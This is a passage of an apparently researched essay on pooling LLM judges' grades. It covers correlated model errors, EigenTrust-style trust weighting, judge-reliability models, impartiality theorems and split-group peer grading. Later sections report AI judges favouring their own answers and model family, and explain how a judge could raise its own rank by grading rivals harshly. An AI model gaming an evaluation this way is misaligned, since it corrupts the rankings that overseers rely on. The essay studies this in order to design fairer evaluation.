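| Chen | 0.53 | 0.46 | 1.46 | 1.37 |

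If ρ is the correlation between unrelated judges, c comes out ahead only when the siblings' correlation exceeds (1 + 3ρ)/4, which is 0.505 when ρ is 0.34. The threshold is the same if we also allow for correlation between the two camps and choose weights that minimize the combined error. So a 3 to 2 majority is usually safe unless the siblings are nearly copies. A one-vote lead is less secure in a larger panel. With five siblings against four unrelated judges, c comes out ahead under all three sets of correlations.

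Anonymity, which lets judges swap their lists of endorsements without changing the ranking, is hard to defend in such cases. If one sibling swaps lists with one unrelated model in the first version of the example, two siblings and an unrelated model endorse b, while a sibling and an unrelated model endorse c. The count is still 3 to 2, but b's endorsers now count as 1.66 effective votes and c's still count as 1.49. The swap has changed which candidate the evidence favors, but an anonymous rule has to give the same ranking. Anonymity is a common assumption in this field. *Voting with Partial Orders* (2024), for example, also uses it to single out approval voting.

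Transitivity has the same problem. If the five judges are ranked equally and give the same number of endorsements, we can match c's two endorsers with two of b's. Agent b has one left over, so even weak transitivity puts b above c. In the extreme case, an added endorser always votes exactly like an existing one and so adds no evidence, but transitivity still requires the candidate to rise. A weaker clause, that an extra endorser never lowers a candidate, would avoid this objection.

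Some judges make a panel worse. For six of the nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, removing that judge alone made the majority vote more accurate. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Gemini was right on about two-thirds of the questions, so its approval wasn't a bad sign, but its errors were so similar to those of Claude and GPT-4o that an equal vote gave it too much influence.

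Ranked independence also hinders any correction, because it lets a rule use the endorsers' ranks but not how the endorsers are related. Arrow's independence is easier to keep, because if each judge has a fixed weight, the order of two candidates still depends only on how the judges compare those two.

### Are stronger models' mistakes more alike?

The largest studies suggest that language models' errors are correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The models agreed 60% of the time on a leaderboard of 71 models, compared with a third of the time if errors were random, and 42% of the time on another leaderboard of 349 models, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers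 and similar size.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion with a measure that also uses the probability a model assigns to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, and the trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions.

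Both studies compare stronger and weaker models of the same period, so they don't show that models in each new generation are more alike than those in the last. They also test how models answer multiple-choice questions, and there is less evidence about how models grade. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), the model OLMo 2 32B compared the coherence of replies to hate speech. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement averaged 0.44 with small models and 0.72 with large ones, but was only 0.21 with human experts. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models that diagnosed students' mistakes agreed with one another at 0.76 to 0.78, but with the human consensus at only 0.52 to 0.60.

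In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with typically 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This comparison is imperfect because the human figures come from earlier research on other questions, and a surprising event makes all forecasters err in the same direction.

At least one result points the other way. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, over 62 tasks, while a group of weaker models averaged 0.90. That study measured drift in models' responses, so it is weak evidence about judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair, at 0.60.

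### What the remedies give up

The simplest remedy is to give each family one vote, divided equally among its members. In the sibling example, c then wins by 2 to 1. This overcorrects, because under any of the measured correlations the siblings together count for more than one vote and the unrelated pair for much less than two. The method gives up anonymity and transitivity. It keeps neutrality and Arrow's independence, and it keeps positive response because each extra endorsement still adds a fraction of a vote. Altman and Tennenholtz proved that only approval voting combines ranked independence with positive response and neutrality, so this method must break ranked independence.

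Another version keeps one judge per family and ignores the rest. It gives up positive response as well, because an endorsement from an excluded judge has no effect. It also may not make the panel more independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a panel of the best judge from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, while the average seven-judge panel had 2.09. The best judges tended to fail on the same hard questions.

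Weighting judges by their measured correlations avoids relying on family names. But if the correlations are measured from the same grades that determine the ranking, the method violates Arrow's independence for the same reason *CoEval*'s weights do. Measuring the correlations beforehand on questions with known answers avoids this, but the method still violates anonymity.

The weights can also be negative. Suppose judge A's errors have a correlation of 0.7 with B's and with C's, while B's and C's have a correlation of only 0.2 with each other. The weights that minimize the error of the average are −0.5 for A and 0.75 each for B and C. An endorsement from A then counts against a candidate, which violates even the weak clause that an endorsement never does harm. Such weights depend on precise estimates of the correlations. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tested the method on four tasks and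 found that it raised the panel's accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on one but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on another. Weighting judges by accuracy made almost no difference.

Choosing a more varied panel requires no change to the pooling rule. If the judges come from outside the ranking, it also doesn't require giving up any of the postulates. In peer grading, however, every candidate is a judge, and leaving out some candidates' votes violates anonymity.

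Variety helps only if it doesn't cost too much accuracy. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two judges accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for the share that both accept:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two judges each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of false claims. Replacing one with a more independent judge that accepts 25% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of 0.26 with the other's, lowers this only to 9.5%.

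The researchers found similarly small gains with 15 open models. They trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other type, the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

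Panels can still be useful. Scarinci and colleagues found that all 21 judges together were right 95.2% of the time, against 92.1% for the best single judge. Using different models also helped: three models with one prompt each scored 91.8% on average, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts. These figures somewhat overstate the panel's accuracy, because experts settled the correct label only where the panel's majority disagreed with the label from the program that generated the data. But when an expert checked 100 of the unanimous verdicts that matched the generated label, none needed correcting. This panel had barely more effective votes than the nine-judge panel, which gained almost nothing over its best member, so the number of effective votes isn't enough to tell whether a panel is useful.

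The quality of a panel's members also matters. Chen tried all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15 models. On a hard test, the panels' majority votes were on average 10 percentage points less accurate than their best members, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When Chen combined models of similar accuracy, three answers from different models beat three from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

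Developers can also look for shared errors without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about claims and their opposites, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is greater. If two judges accept both, they share an error. With a correction for models' tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses errors when both judges consistently choose the same wrong side. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose having a second model read the first model's answer and treating it as a warning sign if the second model assigns that answer a low probability. Evaluators can run both checks before they pool grades, so neither requires them to give up a postulate.

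## What changes when a judge's weight depends on the grades it receives?

Even with a varied panel, someone must decide how much weight each judge should have. Under transitivity, support from a higher-ranked agent counts for more. That is reasonable only if the agents that others rate highly are also better judges. This factual claim can be false, since a good novelist may be a poor critic.

Chang and colleagues explicitly assume in EigenBench that a model whose behavior fits the constitution better is also better at judging how well other models fit it. They doubt that this holds for every value. They write that kind models are probably better at recognizing kindness, but "plainspoken models may not be better at judging plainspokenness".

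Even if the premise is true, it doesn't determine how large the weights should be. When independent judges choose between two answers, the most accurate majority vote gives a judge who is right with probability p a weight proportional to ln(p/(1 − p)). A judge who is right 90% of the time should then get exactly twice the weight of one who is right 75% of the time, but only 1.27 times the weight of one who is right 85% of the time. The weights of EigenBench's top and bottom models differ by a ratio of roughly two to one, but that ratio is based on how much the judges liked the two models' answers, not on how accurately either model judged.

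### Are better models better judges?

In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models answer questions and then mark weaker models' answers to the same questions as correct or incorrect. Models that answered more accurately also tended to mark more accurately. But getting a particular question right made a model only slightly more likely to mark that question well. The correlation was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases after controlling for whether the marked answer was correct. They conclude that answering well doesn't guarantee judging well. However, EigenTrust gives each judge one weight for all questions, so the comparison between models matters more here, and it favors the premise that better answerers are better judges.

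The link is weak partly because the models approved answers too readily. The share of answers that Mistral Large 2 marked correct was about 22 percentage points higher than the share that were correct. Asking each judge to compare the answer with its own earlier one raised the correlation by about 0.35 on average. But a judge that relies on its own wrong answer will reject correct ones, and on MMLU Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the comparison improved marking only for models that had answered more than half the questions correctly.

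Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key, so answering and judging were almost the same skill. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated models more accurate than themselves. In that setup there is a good case for giving accurate models more weight, because a weak judge can't recognize how much better the best models are.

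The main evidence against the premise comes from *The Metanym Game* (Nordfors, 2026). Twelve models wrote templates that can describe several unrelated subjects, such as bacteria looking for food and climbers looking for a summit, depending on the keywords filled in. The models then graded one another's work, and Nordfors scored each model separately as a writer and as a judge of factual errors. Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.0 came second and third as writers but scored only 3.65 and 3.49 as judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro came fifth as a writer but had the highest score as a judge, 7.78.

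Nordfors says that this contradicts EigenBench's premise on factual matters, but it does so only among the top-ranked models. Across all twelve models, the published scores for writing and judging have a rank correlation of 0.85, because the weak writers were also weak judges. The judging scores are also unreliable. One leading judge scored 4.68, 3.81 and 0.01 in three runs of the same game.

Among the eight best models, the judging score correlated at 0.89 with accuracy on GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy on hard questions may therefore be a better sign of a good judge than writing well. This fits Chang and colleagues' caveat, since the premise is most plausible where performing and judging require the same knowledge.

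Other tests suggest that a model's general standing is an unreliable guide to how well it judges. In *RankJudge*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models pairs of conversations in which one conversation had a planted flaw. To get credit, a judge had to pick the better conversation, find the flawed turn and name the type of flaw. Several open-weight models beat leading proprietary ones. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), Llama 3 70B, a model from early 2024, had the scores that correlated best with people's among 54 judges.

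Judges' weights may make little difference on some tasks when the judges are the strongest recent models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol as judges of puzzle answers. Each pair agreed on 95% to 97% of verdicts, and the researchers concluded that judge quality had plateaued. But these judges had reference answers, which peer graders usually lack.

### Why the scores have only one solution

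EigenTrust's definition is circular, but the scores are unique whenever every judge gives some trust to every candidate, as in EigenBench. This follows from the Perron–Frobenius theorem.

Suppose there are five models and every judge gives each of them at least 4% of its trust. Then 20% of all trust is fixed at 4% per model, and only the other 80% can depend on the judges' weights. Applying the formula once to two different sets of weights shrinks the gap between them to at most 80% of its original size. After ten rounds the gap is at most 11% of that size, and it keeps shrinking toward zero. Two different solutions can't exist, because the formula would leave both unchanged and the gap between them would not shrink.

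The guarantee can fail if some judges give others no trust at all. If two groups trust only their own members, any division of weight between the groups solves the equations. Kamvar and colleagues start from equal scores, which in this case gives each group a share proportional to its size, but only because of that starting point.

Methods that update weights one contest at a time don't have this guarantee either. In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games*, the updates to a model's reputation shrink exponentially as the model enters more contests. This keeps reputations stable but may make an early misjudgment hard to correct.

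Uniqueness means that everyone who applies EigenTrust to the same trust matrix gets the same scores. It doesn't make the scores correct, because the matrix contains only the judges' opinions. If every judge preferred longer answers, EigenTrust would still produce one set of scores, with the wordiest models at the top.

### Two camps

Suppose camp A has three models, each of which gives 90% of its trust to members of A. Camp B has two models, each of which gives 70% of its trust to members of B. If a is camp A's share of all trust, then

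a = 0.9a + 0.3(1 − a)

and a is 0.75. Under EigenTrust, camp A gets 75% of all trust. A plain average gives it (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.3)/5, or 66%. EigenTrust gives A more because A's members, who favor A, have 75% of the weight as judges instead of the 60% that their numbers would give them.

The sizes of the camps do not affect their final shares of trust. When the scores settle, the trust flowing from A to B must equal the trust flowing from B to A, so 0.1a = 0.3(1 − a). Camp A gets three times as much trust as B because B's members give away three times as large a share. If A had two models and B had three, with the same percentages, A's share would still be 75%, while the plain average would fall to 54%. With the original camp sizes, A's share would also be 75% if the camps kept 99.9% and 99.7% of their trust, so a difference of 0.2 percentage points would decide which camp came out ahead.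 The plain average would then be close to 60%.

In practice, the percentages may depend on the sizes of the camps. An EigenBench judge divides its trust among all the candidates, so adding models to a camp will usually increase the trust it receives.

Camp A may lead because its answers are better, in which case good judges in both camps will give it most of their trust. But it may also lead because its members have narrower tastes, or because they agree on a mistake that B's members don't make. The trust matrix looks the same in each case, so only outside evidence can tell us which explanation is right.

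Chang and colleagues describe a way to add such evidence. In every round, the formula takes part of each candidate's score from human judgments and the rest from the models. If human judgments have 20% of the weight and split their trust evenly between the two camps, the equation becomes

a = 0.8(0.9a + 0.3(1 − a)) + 0.2 × 0.5

which gives A about 65%. If the human judgments split their trust evenly among the five models instead, A gets 69%, since it has three of the five. Mixing in the human scores only once, after EigenTrust has finished, would lower A's share from 75% to just 70%. Adding them in every round has a larger effect because it also reduces the weight of A's judges.

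However, twenty percent isn't enough to overrule the models. Even if all the trust from the human judgments went to B, A would keep 46%. The result also depends on whose judgments are used. When Chang and colleagues tried the method with six models and two people, the scores from the models alone mostly fell between the two people's scores. Whether more human weight raised or lowered a score would therefore usually have depended on which person received it.

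### Rating the judges separately

The alternative is to estimate how reliable each judge is without looking at its rank as a candidate. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do this by adding one number per judge to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that judge k prefers candidate i to candidate j is

1 / (1 + e^(−γ_k(s_i − s_j)))

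where s_i and s_j are the candidates' scores and γ_k measures how sharply the judge distinguishes between them. If the scores differ by 1, a judge with γ = 2 prefers the better candidate 88% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.5 does so 62% of the time. A judge with γ = 0 chooses at random. The fitting procedure finds the scores and the γs that together make the recorded verdicts most probable, and a judge's verdicts influence the scores in proportion to its γ.

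This method also needs an assumption to get a unique answer. Reversing the sign of every score and every γ leaves the predicted verdicts unchanged, so a ranking and its reverse fit the data equally well. Xu and colleagues exclude the reversed ranking by requiring every γ to be positive, which assumes that no judge systematically prefers worse candidates.

In a test on 20 models from Chatbot Arena with ten AI judges, the method's ranking had a correlation of 0.996 with one based on human votes, compared with 0.970 when all judges counted equally. GPT-4 moved from third place to first, where the researchers think it belongs. But its lead over Claude v1 was only 0.003, and the confidence interval for each score was more than 0.4 wide, so the change at the top means little.

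In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, estimating the judges' reliability raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. The reference ranking came from the same method run on the full data, which gives the method an advantage. The researchers' simulations are stronger evidence for the method. When judges differed in reliability and the model ignored this, more data narrowed the confidence intervals without removing the errors in the scores, so incorrect rankings appeared more certain.

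*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar method called BT-σ. It divides the difference in scores by a number σ_k, which is small for reliable judges. It also uses the probability a judge assigns to each preference instead of only the preferred answer, so it works only with models that reveal those probabilities.

With eight small open models judging news summaries, BT-σ raised the average correlation with human ratings from 0.494 to 0.505. The best single judge, Gemma 2 9B, reached 0.504. On replies in conversations, BT-σ raised the correlation from 0.585 to 0.598. In *Scoring, Reasoning, and Selecting the Best!* (2025), weights inferred from the models' scores also did better than a plain average, which already worked well.

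These methods abandon transitivity, because a candidate near the bottom can have far more weight as a judge than the top candidate. They also violate ranked independence, because two judges with the same rank can have different weights. They violate Arrow's independence as well, because verdicts about a third candidate affect the weights. The 2008 theorem requires a rule to give up only one of transitivity and ranked independence. These methods give up both so that a judge's reliability doesn't have to follow from its rank.

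### When agreement stands in for accuracy

Without an answer key, these methods must infer reliability from patterns in the verdicts. Xu and colleagues warn that γ measures how strongly a judge follows the fitted ranking and is not "a measure of objective correctness". They also assume that judges' errors are independent once the scores and γs are known, which is doubtful for language models.

Shared errors can do more damage under this approach than under equal votes. Nordfors subtracts each judge's average grade and then finds the one set of scores that best explains the remaining differences. A judge's competence is how closely its grades follow those scores. Suppose three judges grade by length and two by accuracy, all five vary their grades equally, and length is unrelated to accuracy. With equal votes, the two who grade by accuracy have 40% of the influence. Under Nordfors' method,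 length would explain the grades best, so those two would get a competence of zero.

Nordfors has a safeguard for cases like this. No model can gain or lose a place among the official judges unless the main pattern in the grades is at least twice as strong as the next one. In the example it is only 1.22 times as strong, so the safeguard blocks any change. With nine judges grading by length and two by accuracy, it would be 2.12 times as strong, and the safeguard would allow changes.

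A simulation by Nordfors shows how heavily such methods penalize dissent. A judge that copied the consensus but reversed a fifth of its verdicts lost most of its competence score. It would have lost as much if every reversal had corrected a mistake. Nordfors therefore uses agreement only for factual questions, on the grounds that competent judges of such questions have only the truth in common. For matters of taste, where agreement may reflect only convention, Nordfors weights judges by how consistently they grade when the score of a fixed reference answer changes.

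Agreement among judges isn't a reliable sign of accuracy elsewhere either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges agreed with one another more than with the reference labels on all seven of its datasets with graded scales. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), evaluators agreed less about models with higher scores (a correlation of −0.51 across 32 models). If that is typical, judges may get their weights mainly from grading weaker models, and those weights would then decide disagreements about the best ones.

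BT-σ relies more on each judge's consistency with itself. On the summaries, its estimates of the judges' reliability had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely the judges preferred x to y, y to z and z to x, but only 0.72 with how well they matched human ratings. A consistent minority can therefore gain weight, which is better than rewarding conformity. But consistent judges can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites two small judges whose grades were highly repeatable but only weakly correlated with a human panel's. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that if most judges are consistent and share a bias, such as a preference for length, BT-σ can't distinguish them from a majority that is right.

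Testing the judges on questions with known answers would address this more directly. But judges who do well on those questions may do worse on the open-ended ones that people want peer grading for.

### When judges see one another's answers

Judges can also become dependent by seeing one another's work, and a copied endorsement adds nothing to the panel's effective votes.

In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had four small open models answer a question, see six answers attributed to invented people, and answer again. On TruthfulQA, the average estimated probability that a model's second answer supported a particular false claim was 14.2% when the model saw no other answers, 32.6% when all six people made the false claim, and 9.0% when all six gave the correct answer. The false answers therefore raised the probability about three and a half times as much as the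 correct answers lowered it.

Six judges then rated the second answers, once without the six people's answers and once with them. Because the rated answer was the same both times, any systematic change came from the judge. On TruthfulQA, Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when the six people were right and lower ones when they were wrong. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5 7B barely changed. The analysis didn't include whether the rated answer agreed with the six people's answers, so it can't show whether the judges were following those answers or comparing the rated answer against them.

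Since the judges moved in different directions, no single correction would work for all of them. In a plain average, opposite changes partly cancel out. Under EigenTrust, the net effect would depend on which judges had the most weight.

The judges disagreed a good deal even without seeing the six people's answers. Agreement among the four open models was 0.235 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judges had trouble recognizing correct answers, which they rated 3.91 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.32 for wrong ones. When Guerra and colleagues gave them the answer key, the averages were 4.90 for correct answers and 1.60 for wrong ones. The statistical model that combined the ratings passed the usual checks for a stable solution, but those checks couldn't show how poorly the judges did without the key.

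EigenBench avoids direct copying because its judges don't see one another's verdicts. When agents debate, though, their discussion may contain evidence a judge needs. Guerra and colleagues suggest that judges first rate the answer without seeing the discussion, then read the discussion and report whether it changes their rating.

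## What changes when judges favour themselves, their relatives or their own rank?

In full peer grading, every model helps rank its own competitors. The impartiality postulate requires that an agent's report have no effect on its own position.

Even when self-grades are dropped, a judge can still improve its own rank by marking down its rivals. In Agents-as-Peers, if one judge cuts a rival's grade from 8 to 1 on every question, the rival's average over eleven judges falls by 7/11, or 0.64 points. The judge's own average doesn't change, but it overtakes the rival if the rival was less than 0.64 points ahead. Margalit and colleagues acknowledge this. A judge that grades everyone else harshly gains in a similar way.

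Impartiality requires that a judge's grades have no influence on its own rank, whatever its motives. A model that gives a rival a low grade because it sincerely judges the answers long-winded gains as much as one that does so to improve its own rank.

If people only want to know which models average at least 7, dropping self-grades is enough to stop a model from affecting its own result. But a model can still affect its position through the grades it gives others when people compare the models' averages.

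Under EigenTrust, a judge can change its own score by changing how it divides its trust among others. Suppose three models, A, B and C, give themselves no trust. A splits its trust evenly between B and C, and C gives 60% to B and 40% to A. If B gives 80% to A and 20% to C, A comes first with 38.6% of all trust and B second with 35.1%. If B instead gives 60% to A and 40% to C, B comes first with 35.4% and A falls to 33.6%. B gains from the shift because C gives B a larger share of its trust than A does.

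### Endorsing a rival has a price

Altman and Tennenholtz (2007) studied this problem for yes-or-no endorsements in *Incentive Compatible Ranking Systems*. They measured an agent's position by counting the agents below it and adding half the number tied with it, including itself. If all n agents tie, each has position n/2. A rule passes their basic test if no agent can change its own position by changing whom it endorses.

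No impartial rule that covers every endorsement graph can satisfy even weak transitivity, and two agents are enough to show this. If neither endorses the other, they tie, and each has position 1. If a endorses b, then b has an endorser and a has none, so b must rank first and a's position falls to 1/2. Agent a has lowered its own position by endorsing b, which impartiality forbids. This argument does not use ranked independence or weak monotonicity.

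Altman and Tennenholtz used the same two graphs to show that positive response conflicts with impartiality, which rules out approval voting. PageRank also fails their test.

An agent can sometimes do better by endorsing others than by staying silent. Suppose a rule scores each agent by adding the endorsements it receives to a third of those it gives. An agent just behind a rival can then overtake it by endorsing two or three agents far down the ranking.

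Altman and Tennenholtz also tried much milder conditions:

- A new endorsement never makes an agent fall behind anyone it was level with or ahead of.
- If everyone who endorses x also endorses y, then y ranks at least as high as x.
- Putting two groups together, with no endorsements between them, leaves the order within each group unchanged.

They required all agents to tie when nobody endorses anybody, and excluded rules that give the same ranking regardless of the endorsements. An impartial rule can then meet any one of the three conditions, but not two at once.

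The proof for the last two conditions starts from the smallest graph on which the rule doesn't tie everyone, where smallest means the fewest endorsements and then the fewest agents. Let v be one of its n agents that endorses someone. Without v's endorsements the graph would be smaller and everyone would tie, so an impartial rule must give v the middle position, n/2. If an agent that neither gives nor receives endorsements joins, the others keep their order, and the newcomer ranks no higher than the lowest of them because it has no endorsers. Some agent ranks below v, so the newcomer does too, and v's position rises to n/2 + 1. But if v then withdrew its endorsements, everyone would tie and v's position would be (n + 1)/2, so v can change its own position by half a place.

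The rules that meet a single condition are of no practical use. One such rule ties everyone unless a particular agent p endorses a particular agent q. If p does, q comes first, a third agent comes last, and everyone else, including p, ties in the middle. Agent p has the same position either way, but the rule ignores everyone else's endorsements.

Even this rule is impartial only on average. An agent that cares only about first place would prefer a tie among everyone, broken by lot, to a guaranteed place in the middle. Only constant rules give no agent a reason to change its endorsements, whatever value the agent puts on each place.

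### When models rank themselves too

A similar conflict arises when each member of a group ranks everyone, itself included, and a rule must combine these rankings into one without ties. In *Impartial Rank Aggregation*, Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2023) proved that no such rule can both be impartial and respect unanimity.

With three models, the proof changes one ballot at a time.

1. All three submit the ranking B, C, A. By unanimity, this is the result.
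2. C changes its ballot to A, B, C. By impartiality, C stays second. Everyone still ranks B above C, so B stays first.
3. B makes the same change. By impartiality, B stays first, so A is not first.
4. A makes the same change. By impartiality, A's position stays the same, so A is still not first. But all three ballots now read A, B, C, and unanimity requires A to come first.

The same argument works for any group of two or more. Unlike Arrow's theorem, it doesn't use independence. It also replaces the ban on dictators with impartiality, which is stronger because a dictator could choose its own rank. The Kemeny–Young method, as used in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, respects unanimity, so it can't be impartial once a tie-break settles any ties.

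Cembrano and colleagues found two ways to weaken unanimity. With five or more agents, an impartial rule can return the shared ranking whenever all ballots are identical. With four or more, an impartial rule can let every agent reach every position while guaranteeing that an agent who moves up on someone's ballot never moves down in the result. It is an open question whether an impartial rule can give this guarantee and make every possible ranking reachable.

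These constructions prove that such rules exist, but the rules make poor evaluation methods. The rule for identical ballots uses only three agents' rankings, and each pair of those agents determines the third one's place. The other rule uses only whether each agent ranks one designated rival above itself, so with twelve models the result depends on just twelve yes-or-no answers.

A judge might instead care about the whole ranking rather than just its own place. Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, assumes that each voter wants a result that disagrees with its own ranking on as few pairs of alternatives as possible. With five or more alternatives and an even number of voters, as when six models rank one another, every rule that respects unanimity and treats voters alike sometimes lets a voter get a closer result by submitting a false ranking. A computer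 search established the base cases, and a proof-checking program verified the theorem.

Lederer also measured how much a voter can gain by counting the pairs on which the result agrees with the voter's true ranking. With six alternatives, a voter under the Kemeny–Young method can in the worst case multiply this count by a factor between 9 and 15. The factor is only 4 for a rule that orders alternatives by the worst rank any voter gives them. Among peers, however, this rule would badly undermine impartiality, since any model could send a rival to the bottom by ranking it last. A rule that protects a ranking from judges with strong opinions therefore may not protect it from judges with a stake in the result.

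### Splitting the models into groups

Impartiality is also hard to achieve when a rule selects only one winner instead of producing a whole ranking. Suppose the rule must always pick an agent with the most endorsements, and x and y endorse each other while nobody else endorses anyone. The rule has to pick one of them, say x. Agent y can then make itself the winner by withdrawing its endorsement of x, because that leaves y as the only agent with an endorsement.

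Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, trace this line of work to Alon and colleagues (2011) and to Holzman and Moulin (2013). Holzman and Moulin studied impartial rules for groups in which each member nominates one person for an office. Alon and colleagues showed that no deterministic impartial rule always selects the best-supported agents, and then designed randomized rules that come close.

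A simple rule of this kind makes each agent either a judge or a candidate by coin toss. The candidate with the most endorsements from judges wins. No agent can affect its own chances, because judges can't win and candidates can't vote. The most endorsed agent is a candidate half the time, and on average half of its endorsers are then judges. So the winner has, on average, at least a quarter as many endorsements as the most endorsed agent.

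To rank everyone, each group can judge the other. Suppose six models deserve the grades in the table, and every judge knows it.

| Model | Group | Grade | Place by average | Place after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 1st | Tied 1st |
| D | 2 | 9 | 2nd | Tied 1st |
| B | 1 | 8 | 3rd | Tied 3rd |
| C | 1 | 7 | 4th | Tied 5th |
| E | 2 | 6 | 5th | Tied 3rd |
| F | 2 | 5 | 6th | Tied 5th |

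1. The organizers divide the models by lot into A, B and C on one side and D, E and F on the other.
2. D, E and F grade the first group, which gives the order A, B, C.
3. A, B and C grade the second group, which gives the order D, E, F.
4. The winners of the two groups share first place, the runners-up share third, and the last two share fifth.

Suppose B cuts D's grade from 9 to 1. In a plain average of five judges, D would fall from 9 to 7.4, and B, with 8, would move up to second. After the split, D's average from A, B and C falls to 6.33, which still beats E. Even if D had dropped below E, B would have stayed in third place, because only D, E and F decide B's rank in its group.

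The merging step must ignore the grades. If the organizers merged the groups by average grade, D's 6.33 would put it behind B, and B would gain after all.

This requirement makes the method less accurate. Of the 15 pairs of models, the split leaves three tied and ranks one in the wrong order, placing E above C although every judge prefers C. When twelve models are split randomly into two groups of six, the two best models land in the same group 45% of the time, and the second-best then ties for third. Organizers can reduce the problem by using an earlier test with known answers to form equally strong groups.

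Repeating the split many times and ranking the models by their average place would even out the luck, but it would also let a model influence its own final rank again, because it can change its rivals' average places even though it can't change its own.

In a group of twelve, the split leaves each model with six judges instead of eleven. If the judges' errors are as correlated as those in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the number of effective votes falls only from 2.24 to 2.03.

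### How much do judges favor themselves and their relatives?

Most of the twelve models in Agents-as-Peers graded their own answers higher than the other models graded them, even though the judges didn't see which model had written each answer. Several models showed no difference or graded themselves lower. The gap is an imperfect measure of favouritism because it also depends on how harshly a model grades. A harsh judge may give its own answers lower grades than its peers give them on average, and still grade them higher than everyone else's answers.

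Self-preference may also reflect poor judgment. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because it can't solve the question, and might have chosen that answer whoever had written it.

Answer quality is another complication, as *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows for families of models. The study used four older open families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, giving 9,312 verdicts. No judge assessed its own answers.

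Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others does not reliably measure family preference, because the result had a correlation of 0.95 with the strength of the family's answers. Qwen, whose answers were the strongest, looks heavily biased at 16.0 percentage points, while Yi, whose answers were the weakest, looks neutral at −0.4.

Awuni and colleagues therefore asked whether a family gets more support from its own judge than from the other three.

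| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the others | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

All four families favor their own, and Yi does so as much as Qwen. (Llama's difference is 3.4 before rounding.) The effect was just as strong after the researchers accounted for which answers two human annotators preferred.

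Judges may favour their own family partly because its text is familiar. Text from a judge's own family was about twice as predictable to it, per token, as text from other families. Controlling for predictability reduced the measured preference by 61%. This doesn't prove that predictability causes the preference, since good answers might also be more predictable to a judge.

The true preference could be larger than these figures. In 55.4% of comparisons, the judge chose a different winner when the answers appeared in the opposite order. Awuni and colleagues counted these cases as ties, which hides any preference in them. In the remaining comparisons, the average preference was 21.1 points instead of 6.7, but those comparisons come disproportionately from judges whose choices changed less often with answer order, so the higher figure isn't a better estimate.

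In a large panel, one relative has a small effect. If one of eleven judges is a relative who gives a candidate 6.7 points of extra support, the candidate's average support rises by 0.6 points. If four relatives each do so, it rises by 2.4 points.

### What happens when the judge changes

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested newer judges and registered their hypotheses in advance. Five models re-judged 4,000 pairs of answers that Chatbot Arena visitors had already voted on. The answers came from nine other systems, so no judge graded its own. Han and Kim expected a median Kendall's tau above 0.8 between the judges' rankings and the voters' ranking. The median was 0.67, and individual judges ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

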